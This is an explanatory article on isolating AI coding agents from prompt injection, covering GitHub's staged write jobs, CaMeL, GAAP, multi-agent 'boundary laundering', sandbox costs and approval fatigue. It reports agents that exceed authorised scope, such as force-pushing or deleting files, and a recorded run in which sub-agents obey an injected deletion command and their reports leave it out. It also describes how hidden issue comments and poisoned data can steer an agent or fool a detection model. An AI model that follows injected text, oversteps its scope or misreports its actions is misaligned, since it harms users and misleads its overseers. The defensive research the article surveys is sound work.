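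1. A job checks that the person who started the run has the required role in the project.
2. Another job cleans the text of the issue. It converts HTML tags to plain text in parentheses, which makes the hidden comment visible, and replaces web addresses outside the approved domains with "(redacted)".
3. The agent starts in a container with read-only permissions. All its web traffic goes through a firewall that permits only listed domains.
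4. The agent repairs the code and runs the tests. To open a pull request, it calls a tool that checks the request's format and adds a line to a file. The tool reports success, although nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
5. When the agent finishes, the job masks any known secrets in the output files and uploads the files as an artifact, which later jobs can download.
6. A detection job gives the proposed actions, the code changes and the original prompt to a model that looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the model reports a threat, the run ends and GitHub writes nothing.
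7. A separate job with write permission downloads the artifact, validates the request and opens the pull request.

The credentials are spread across several containers and jobs:

| Component | Credential it holds | What a hijacked agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | At most a read-only GitHub token | Read whatever the token covers |
| API proxy container | Model token | Call the model, without seeing the token |
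| Tool gateway and the tool containers it starts | Tokens for GitHub and other connected services | Use the tools the workflow permits, without seeing the tokens |
| Write job | GitHub token with write permission | Nothing directly, because the job starts after the agent has finished |

GitHub's stated aim was for agents to have no access to secrets, but its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) allows the agent a read-only token. An attacker who copied that token could read the source code of a private repository, though the token reveals little if the repository is public.

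The API proxy is a credential proxy for the model token. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container, so a malicious dependency could also call the model while the tests run.

The agent also needs the compilers and other tools installed on the runner, so GitHub gives the container read-only access to the runner's files. It hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. The architecture document also describes a more permissive mode in which the agent can read and write the runner's home directory. An operator who uses that mode has to check that earlier steps left no login files there.

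### Whose text the agent may read

The stranger's issue might not reach the agent. Before content from a public repository reaches the model, GitHub's tool gateway by default removes anything written by someone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. The developer can lower this threshold, or a trusted reviewer can approve an individual issue by adding a label.

In this case, approval by label would also approve the hidden comment, which the developer has never seen. The cleaning stage would expose the comment and remove the attacker's web address, but leave the rest of the instruction. An attacker could also do without an address by asking the agent to put the data in the pull request's description.

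### What the write job checks

Before calling GitHub, the write job checks the format of the proposed operations, counts the operations of each type, cleans the text, filters links, confirms the target repository and resolves references to other items, always in that order. If the developer allows at most three new issues per run and a hijacked agent proposes four, the job rejects the whole batch. Operations on another repository fail unless the developer has listed it by its exact name.

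Permissions also differ by operation. A job that creates issues can't change code, while one that opens pull requests needs permission to write to the repository. That permission also allows other code changes, so the job's program has to restrict what it does. The program is fixed before the run and never takes instructions from the issue.

The checks on content are weaker than those on type, number and target. The masking step looks for exact secret values, so it would miss a key that the agent had encoded. The detection model reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so an injection could cause it to report no threat. The model can't write anything itself, but the next job proceeds if it approves. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still stay within every configured limit and produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate. A back door in the proposed fix would be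 an example.

### When the privileged side trusts the agent's files

The step that writes can become a confused deputy if it relies on files the agent controls. GitHub's specification describes such an attack. A process that holds the GitHub token searches the workspace for the local copy of a repository to commit and push the changes. The agent can write to the same workspace, so an injected instruction could make it plant a folder whose Git configuration names a different repository. The process might then push from the wrong folder or run a command the attacker put in the configuration.

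GitHub's process therefore checks a list the compiler made before it searches, and uses only a Git command that reads a setting without running other programs. A planted folder could still supply the content for a push to a permitted repository.

Saved memory can carry an attack from one run to the next. A run that reads strangers' text might store a false result, and a later run restricted to trusted text might then load it as fact. GitHub keeps a separate branch of the saved data for each trust level. Less trusted runs can read data from more trusted ones, but not the other way round.

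Private data can also leak without any misuse of write permission. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security extracted private repository data by posting one malicious issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the attack to a workflow with excessive permissions and a safeguard that attackers could bypass with persuasive wording. Staging the writes doesn't prevent this if the agent can read private data and the write job may publish the agent's text. The October version of GitHub's specification lists this threat and, by default, restricts publishing by workflows that handle private data. In strict mode, developers can't turn the restriction off.

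### A model that acts without reading

Opening a pull request follows fixed rules, so ordinary code can do it. An assistant that handles email or files has to choose among many actions, which usually requires a model. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes references between them.

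If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user. An instruction in the email can distort the summary but can't cause a tool call, because the model that calls tools has seen only the two names.

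Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. It also fails when a user pastes malicious text into the request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a further gap that he credits researchers at Google DeepMind with identifying. An attacker can change a value used in the user's intended actions without changing the sequence of those actions. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model then sends the document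 there.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to close this gap. Before anything untrusted arrives, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from.

To send Bob a reminder, the program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. The interpreter marks the address as derived from the email. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy, which might allow a known address and require the user's approval for any other. CaMeL calls these marks capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they are labels on data that record its source and who may read it.

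Untrusted text can't add steps to the fixed plan, but it can affect which steps run. If the program contains a branch such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", the text of the invoice can determine whether the reminder is sent. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about leaving that to ordinary users.

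In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates industrial maintenance work to four specialised agents. After removing 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, they tested five models on the remaining 112, with and without CaMeL in every agent. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

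Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before it saw any results. Sometimes a tool's answer showed that another step was necessary, but the plan didn't include it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, which the plan then used without detecting the mismatch. The researchers had switched off all data policies, so these failures came from the fixed plan alone. Policies that block or query some values would probably cause more.

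Better models may reduce the loss in task completion, but the evidence is mixed. Stanley and colleagues, whose system is described below, found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5. They also cite a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps.

How to fix a bug depends heavily on what the agent finds. A CaMeL plan could give the issue and the source files to the quarantined model, get back a patch, run the tests and propose the change. If the tests failed, the plan could repeat those steps, but it couldn't switch to an approach that the privileged model hadn't foreseen. The patch would also remain untrusted.

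### GAAP and the user's private data

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which addresses a narrower problem. GAAP controls which private data can leave through the agent's tools. It assumes that an attacker may control the model's output, and it doesn't try to keep injected instructions out of the agent's plan. It uses information-flow control, a general technique that labels data and applies those labels to everything computed from it.

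Take a user who wants to check in for a flight:

1. The request names the data without including it, for example "use my date of birth". GAAP keeps the actual value in its own database.
2. The model writes a plan in a simple language made for this purpose.
3. GAAP's interpreter looks up the date and labels it. Any text that includes the date gets the same label.
4. Before the plan sends the text to the airline, GAAP checks whether the user has already allowed the airline to have a date of birth. If there is no recorded decision, it asks.
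5. GAAP records the disclosure. If the airline's confirmation arrives a day later and the agent tries to email it to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the date of birth.

A GAAP plan can also send results back to the model and request a new plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow. The labels on those results then apply to every call in the new plan. When GAAP blocks a call, it labels the error message too, so that an attacker can't learn anything from whether a later call happens.

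The researchers tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, although some attacks could work on only a few of them. None succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least one task against an undefended agent, as did five against an agent with a second model judging its tool calls and five against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes rules for those calls.

| Measure | Undefended agent | GAAP |
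|---|---|---|
| Task success on AgentDyn | Baseline | About 10% lower |
| Average time per task on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Model cost for both benchmarks | $28.25 | $80.78 |

On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent. For this comparison, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't include failures caused by a refusal.

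In a separate test, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task when it remembered earlier answers, compared with 3.8 when it didn't. Of the 100 tasks, 80 were variations on the other 20, which made remembered answers unusually useful. GAAP guarantees that private data goes only where the user has agreed, so the guarantee doesn't protect a user who approves every request.

GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an injected instruction can still make the agent delete a file or add a back door if doing so discloses nothing. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for assistants that use well-defined tools, and they note that the shell scripts that coding agents improvise are harder to analyse. GAAP would therefore be a poor fit for the bug fix.

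### What can cross the boundary

All of these designs pass output from the component that reads untrusted text to the one that acts. The form of that output determines how much an attacker can do with it.

| What crosses | Example in the bug fix | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary of the issue | Put instructions in front of the model that acts |
| Structured field | The name of the faulty file, chosen from a list | Cause a wrong but valid choice |
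| Reference | A name that stands for the issue's text | Influence whatever finally opens the text |

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the danger of free text with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user wanted to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, an orchestrator had its quarantined model summarise them, and a notification agent sent the message. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

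CaMeL kept the injected instruction from changing the plans of the database agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the injected instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it moves from one agent to another.

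The paper also proves that the problem is general. If an agent reads an untrusted source and can delegate work to another agent, some user request will lead it to put what it read into the other agent's instructions. If the agent can't delegate but has a parent agent, the parent can call it twice and include the first answer in the second request. The proof assumes that agents can pass one tool's result to another, which is the usual reason for having several agents.

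The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of named variables. The message contains the instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. Everything else goes in the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The orchestrator's message becomes "send the provided content to the recipient", with the content and the recipient attached as variables.

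The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

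Roughly nine attacks got past CaMeL in individual agents, and all of them used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them on its own, so the test provides little evidence about stronger attacks. The interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies. It can treat a value as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition, which might let an attacker influence a message.

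Structured fields keep new instructions from reaching the step that writes if ordinary code checks the fields against a fixed format or list. Willison describes a design in which each sub-agent reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can't reach the coordinator, but they can still make the sub-agent misclassify the file as an invoice, which would then be forwarded to the accounts department.

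A strict format can also hide a failure. When Stanley and colleagues tried a version of GAAP that used ordinary Python, one plan required a quarantined model to return a total price. The website had served an error page, so the model returned $0, and the plan used that figure.

References reveal the least to the acting model, but they also leave it unable to notice when something is wrong. In one test of GAAP, the plan had the quarantined model find the latest email about a password reset. The model chose one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that sender's address without checking it. A person or a model that had seen the email might have stopped. Ordinary code on the acting side can restore some of this protection by checking the value, for example against a list of known senders.

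### A verifier that followed the same instruction

Adding an agent to check another agent's work doesn't help much if both read the same malicious text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which an orchestrator had to summarise a web page about Python that contained an instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent deleted the file and returned the summary. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the page again, confirmed that the summary covered the right topics, and also carried out the deletion command.

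The run's record contradicted both reports, yet the orchestrator accepted them and kept both sub-agents in charge. Its final answer presented the summary without mentioning the missing file. A single run with one set of models can't show how often such failures happen, but it illustrates why a summary deserves no more trust than its source. The sub-agent that wrote the summary had read the malicious text, and the summary omitted the one event that would have revealed the attack.

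A harness can compare the files before and after each sub-agent runs instead of relying on the sub-agent's report of what it did. CapScope would have blocked the deletion if the sub-agents had been limited to reading. GitHub's write job likewise works from the recorded operations and the actual code changes rather than the agent's account of them.

### The Rule of Two across sessions

Developers can quickly check such designs against the Rule of Two, an extension of the lethal trifecta. It allows an agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this limit to a session, the period during which a model keeps the same conversation.

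If a task needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, Meta says a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but insufficient. Removing a property makes the agent less useful, and requiring human approval shifts the burden to users, who often approve without looking. Meta itself says that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says that the rule supplements least privilege.

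Boundary laundering can also get around a rule applied to each session separately. A developer could give one session untrusted input and private data, and give a second session the ability to send messages. Each session satisfies the rule, but if the first passes a free-text summary to the second, the summary can carry both the stolen data and the instruction to send it. Meta's advice to interrupt the path from untrusted input to private data to external action still works, as long as the developer traces that path across sessions.

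For the bug fix, GitHub's design separates the agent that reads the stranger's issue from the job that writes the changes. The agent reads the issue and a public library and has no private data to disclose, and the write job can only open a pull request on that library. The hidden comment can still lead the agent to propose a back door and describe it as part of the repair. The developer reviewing the pull request therefore has to read the code changes and not rely on the description, which the agent wrote after reading the comment.

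## What isolation costs in usefulness

Before an isolated agent could start on the bug report, the developer had to write a launch script and proxy rules and create a GitHub token with narrow permissions. An unrestricted agent could have started at once. Isolation also takes work to maintain, and an isolated agent may fail at tasks because it lacks a permission, take longer, or interrupt the user to request approval. But isolation can reduce interruptions overall, because an agent that can do little damage needs less supervision.

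### Work that needs a secret after setup

Codex's cloud version deletes secrets before the agent starts work, but some projects need them. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer needed a GitHub token to download the private repositories their projects depended on. The token was present when they tested the setup script but missing when a real task ran, so the agent couldn't build the projects or run their tests. OpenAI's support staff replied that Codex now passed secrets to the setup script in a temporary file, which it deleted afterwards. The developer confirmed that the script could then read the token.

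That failure seems to have been a fault in how Codex delivered secrets, but the same developer also had a problem caused by the design. The repositories accepted only signed commits, so the developer had to download each of the agent's changes, sign it and push it again. The developer wanted to install the signing key during setup instead, but that would leave a copy of the key in the container, where an injected command could use it to sign malicious code in the developer's name.

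Another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, concerns a program that calls several language models and therefore needs API keys whenever it runs. Between them, the two threads raise these workarounds:

| Workaround | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|
| Copy private dependencies into the repository | Somebody has to keep the copies up to date |
| Download them in the setup script | The agent can't add a private dependency later in the task |
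| Store the keys as ordinary environment variables | The agent can read the keys, and so can any injected command |
| Create keys for the agent and discard them afterwards | An attacker can use the keys until the developer cancels them |
| Leave tests that need real services to the developer | The agent can't check that part of its work |

Storing the keys as ordinary variables is the easiest of these, but it undoes the protection. One participant has the agent write the tests but run only those that need no secrets, and later runs the rest personally. The participant now sees this arrangement as an advantage, but also often merges the agent's changes before reviewing them, which would let a back door into the project. A credential proxy would be better for the API keys, since the program could run with placeholders.

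### Deleting a permission or attaching a condition

Deleting a permission does more harm when many tasks share it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, reusable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. One example is a skill that analyses a code repository, collects details about the computer and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is right if the user requested it, but excessive if the user wanted only a local summary.

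SkillScope generates requests that a user might make and replays each one with a suspect action removed. It treats the action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it. The researchers compared this with deleting the excessive actions outright:

| Change to the skill | Legitimate tasks completed | Tasks with equivalent output |
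|---|---|---|
| Delete the action | 144 of 249 | 130 of 249 |
| Allow it only when the task requires it | 249 of 249 | 236 of 249 |

The conditions also cut the number of times an excessive action ran in a task by 89%, from 472 to 54. But SkillScope derives them from requests it generated itself, so the perfect completion rate may not extend to requests unlike those. Many of the conditions are also just text that the model has to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed a condition among the surrounding instructions, and an injection might cause a model to ignore one.

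Deleting a skill did so much damage here because one skill serves many kinds of request. The developer's launch script, by contrast, withholds the AWS keys from a single run and leaves them available for other work.

### Testing which tools a task needs

To withhold permissions without breaking tasks, an operator has to know which ones each task needs. Predicting this from a task's description is error-prone, and Noyan's classifier withheld a necessary permission on 21% of tasks. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that runs a task in a resettable sandbox, removes some of the agent's tools and checks whether the task still succeeds. The system uses these trials to train a model that predicts the effect of removing other combinations of tools, then groups similar tasks into roles, each with a fixed set of tools.

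In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Agents with full access used the terminal in 31% of runs, so a method based on past use would have kept it. But removing the terminal made no measurable difference, because the agent could read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

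The researchers compared PRISM against full access and six other methods, using 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. They also measured blast radius, the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from the worst possible entry point.

| Method | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed | Tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | No limit | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
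| RoleMiner | Roles based on past tool use | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| GNRM | The same, but tolerates errors in the records | 67.8% | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| ToolEmu filter | Disables tools rated as risky | 70.9% | 17.4 | 44.9% |
| GuardAgent | Reviews actions as they happen | 75.8% | 16.1 | 39.2% |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from untrusted data | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | Rules for each class of task | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
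| PRISM | Experiments with tools removed | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM removed 78.3% of the tools, and the success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In AgentDojo's 486 injection cases, agents took a high-risk action 6.1% of the time with PRISM, compared with 58.2% with full access.

These results come from simulated environments and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return more varied results, so a tool that looked unnecessary in the simulation might be needed in practice. PRISM also required 512 trial runs per benchmark, which a company with many similar tasks could justify more easily than a developer with one bug to fix. In 6.8% of sessions, it couldn't confidently assign the task to a role, so the user had to confirm any extra permissions.

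### A gate that approves what the sandbox refuses

Controls that work well separately can block legitimate work if their boundaries differ. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) studied a system in which a planner proposes an action, a policy gate written in ordinary code approves or refuses it, an executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works once and covers only the exact file contents the gate checked.

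Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. They included 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command. The others involved changing an action after its approval or breaking part of the system. The results for four of the versions show what each stage added:

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
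| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system without an operating-system sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system with the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox produced the last large drop in successful attacks, but it also caused all six blocked tasks, out of 54 in total. The gate allowed files in both the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so a task the gate had approved could still fail when it tried to save a file. An operator could avoid some of these failures by generating both rules from one list.

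The bottom row comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran disguised commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect. That 7.6% rate is almost the same as the model's, but the model hadn't predicted that any of those five commands would succeed. One deleted a file on a different drive from the workspace, where the sandbox didn't block deletions.

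Jing also tested the simplest alternative, an instruction telling the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. With only this instruction, Claude Opus 5 ran 29 of 30 normal cases but permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks. GPT-6 Astra ran every normal case and permitted every attack. Jing assumed nobody was there to refuse a request for approval and counted each request as permission, so the models would do better with an attentive user. Jing tested the models and the full system on different samples, so the comparison is approximate.

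### Added time

Starting an isolated environment and checking permissions usually take little time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party apps, added less than 30% to the time for most queries tested. It also reports that DeltaBox can restore a sandbox to an earlier state in a few milliseconds by saving only what changed. In Jing's system, the gate's check took 4 to 6 milliseconds when the log was empty.

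Extra model calls can add minutes when a model has to plan again after a refusal or pass work to another agent. In tests by Bouras and colleagues, CapScope completed almost as many repairs as unrestricted agents but took more than twice as long on average. GAAP was also much slower than an undefended agent, and Stanley and colleagues found that it misinterpreted about 2% of tasks that the undefended agent had interpreted correctly.

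A delay matters less if nobody is waiting. An overnight repair that takes five minutes instead of two makes almost no difference to the developer. But if the agent stops after one minute to request approval and the developer doesn't see the prompt until morning, the agent does no work for the rest of the night.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but prompted the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, which it calls approval fatigue.

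Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful in a test environment than on their own projects, but the decline over a session still supports Anthropic's account of fatigue.

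Users look carefully at some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans appear less often than single commands and are easier to judge.

A sandbox reduces the need for permission prompts by limiting the damage a command can do. Before the developer's agent runs the library's tests on an unprotected laptop, somebody has to judge whether the test code is safe. If the tests run in a sandbox that can write only to the project and contact only three hosts, the harness can run them without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. A team whose agents often need new hosts would probably see a smaller reduction.

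Isolation can give an agent more autonomy. Inside a container with restricted network access, the agent can work unattended for hours. The user decides only about exceptions, such as contacting a new host, so there are fewer decisions to make and each one matters more.

Many users remove the prompts even without such a boundary. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. As of June 2026, about 43% of users of the command-line version had a rule approving any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

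### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode also reduces interruptions, because a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages, the first of which is a quick filter. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so a slower second check runs on whatever it flags. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees.

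When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try another approach. A mistaken block therefore usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or stops if nobody is present.

The same classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised, for example by force-pushing after a request to "clean up the PR". That figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

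An independent test found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The products' automatic checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the task's proper scope and blocked 10% to 37% of those within it. These tasks were harder than Anthropic's sample of everyday tool calls because the requests often didn't state the limits. In one, the user wanted old experiment files deleted but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits.

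The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component or branches the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% and 8% | 42% and 2% |
| Codex | 92% and 20–26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% and 20% | 29% and 2% |

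The rates before the change differ slightly from those in the original runs because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues derived these sentences from the benchmark's answers, and a real user might forget to state a limit. But the improvement in both columns shows that a clearer request can make an agent both safer and less obstructive. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help.

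A classifier is more convenient than a sandbox because nobody has to configure each new tool. But it evaluates one action at a time and can be wrong, so Anthropic's documentation says it is "not an isolation boundary".

### Keeping the arrangement working

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure every new capability. To run all of Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, the user has to allow writes to the project, Claude Code's own settings and a temporary folder. The user also has to allow connections to the model provider's address and, for ordinary logins, two more domains. If the settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, but with stricter defaults, so a successful start doesn't prove that it loaded the user's rules.

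One set of rules may also not suit every step of a task. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of installing packages, which needs network access and permission to write to the dependency folder. The tests that follow should have neither. The operator can give each step its own sandbox, which requires more configuration, or leave the tests with access they don't need.

Such problems led Anthropic to change the design of Cowork. It moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine because the loop has to keep working when the machine fails to start. It also moved out local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that connect the agent to other software. Inside the machine, these servers were hard to audit and tended to break when Anthropic updated the machine. Some couldn't work inside at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database.

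The local servers now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. Running them this way is more reliable, but the virtual machine no longer limits what a flawed or malicious server can reach. Remote tool servers never ran on the user's computer, so the change didn't affect them.

Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from companies' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine isolated the agent from the host, but it also prevented this software from inspecting what the agent did, so all of its activity appeared as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company that has to monitor every computer may therefore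 prefer a weaker boundary that its software can inspect, or run agents on servers with their own monitoring.

Jing's log lost about 10% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

### Strict defaults or defaults matched to the user

Product designers can give everyone the same strict boundary or adjust the boundary to how well each user can judge the agent's actions. Anthropic took the second approach. It relied on developers to judge Claude Code's prompts but gave Cowork's office users a virtual machine.

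The later evidence weakens the case for relying on developers' judgement. Someone who can recognise a dangerous command may still miss it among fifty harmless ones, as most of the professional testers did. Experience seems to change how people supervise. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off track. Interrupting can keep a long task on course, but it doesn't help against a single command that sends out a key.

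The main objection to strict defaults for everyone is that people turn off controls that get in their way. The payroll company Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. A sandbox that regularly breaks the build could have the same effect.

This objection is strong for network and file restrictions but weak for unused credentials. A developer fixing a bug won't notice that the AWS keys are missing, so they have no reason to turn that protection off. It would make sense to withhold credentials from agents by default, for all users, and let capable users loosen the network and file rules. They should do this before the agent starts reading, so that injected text can't influence the request.

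### Choosing a setup for each task

The right setup depends mainly on which secrets the work needs, whether the agent will read untrusted text, and how hard a mistake would be to undo.

| Task | Setup | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug in the public issue | Sandbox with three permitted hosts, and a token for this library behind the proxy | Writing the rules the first time |
| Fix a bug in a project with private packages | The same, plus a download-only token that the setup script uses and then discards | Running setup again to add a package |
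| Test code that calls AWS | A tool outside the sandbox that holds keys for an empty test account | Building the tool, or running these tests by hand |
| Tidy up the developer's own code | Sandbox that can contact only the model, with no permission prompts | No web searches or new packages |
| Delete old branches | An agent that lists candidates, and a script that deletes the ones the developer selects | Reading the list |
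| Release a new version | No agent; the developer publishes after reviewing the changes | One manual step per release |

The bug fix is one of the easier tasks to isolate, because the library uses only public packages and its tests need no secrets. Most of the work is writing the launch script and the proxy rules, which the developer can reuse for the next issue.

If a test needs a fourth host, the run will fail. The developer can then check the proxy's log and, if the library really uses that host, add it to the allowlist and start a new session. Letting the agent request the host during the task would be quicker than repeating the run, but by then the agent will have read the stranger's issue, and the request might come from the hidden comment.
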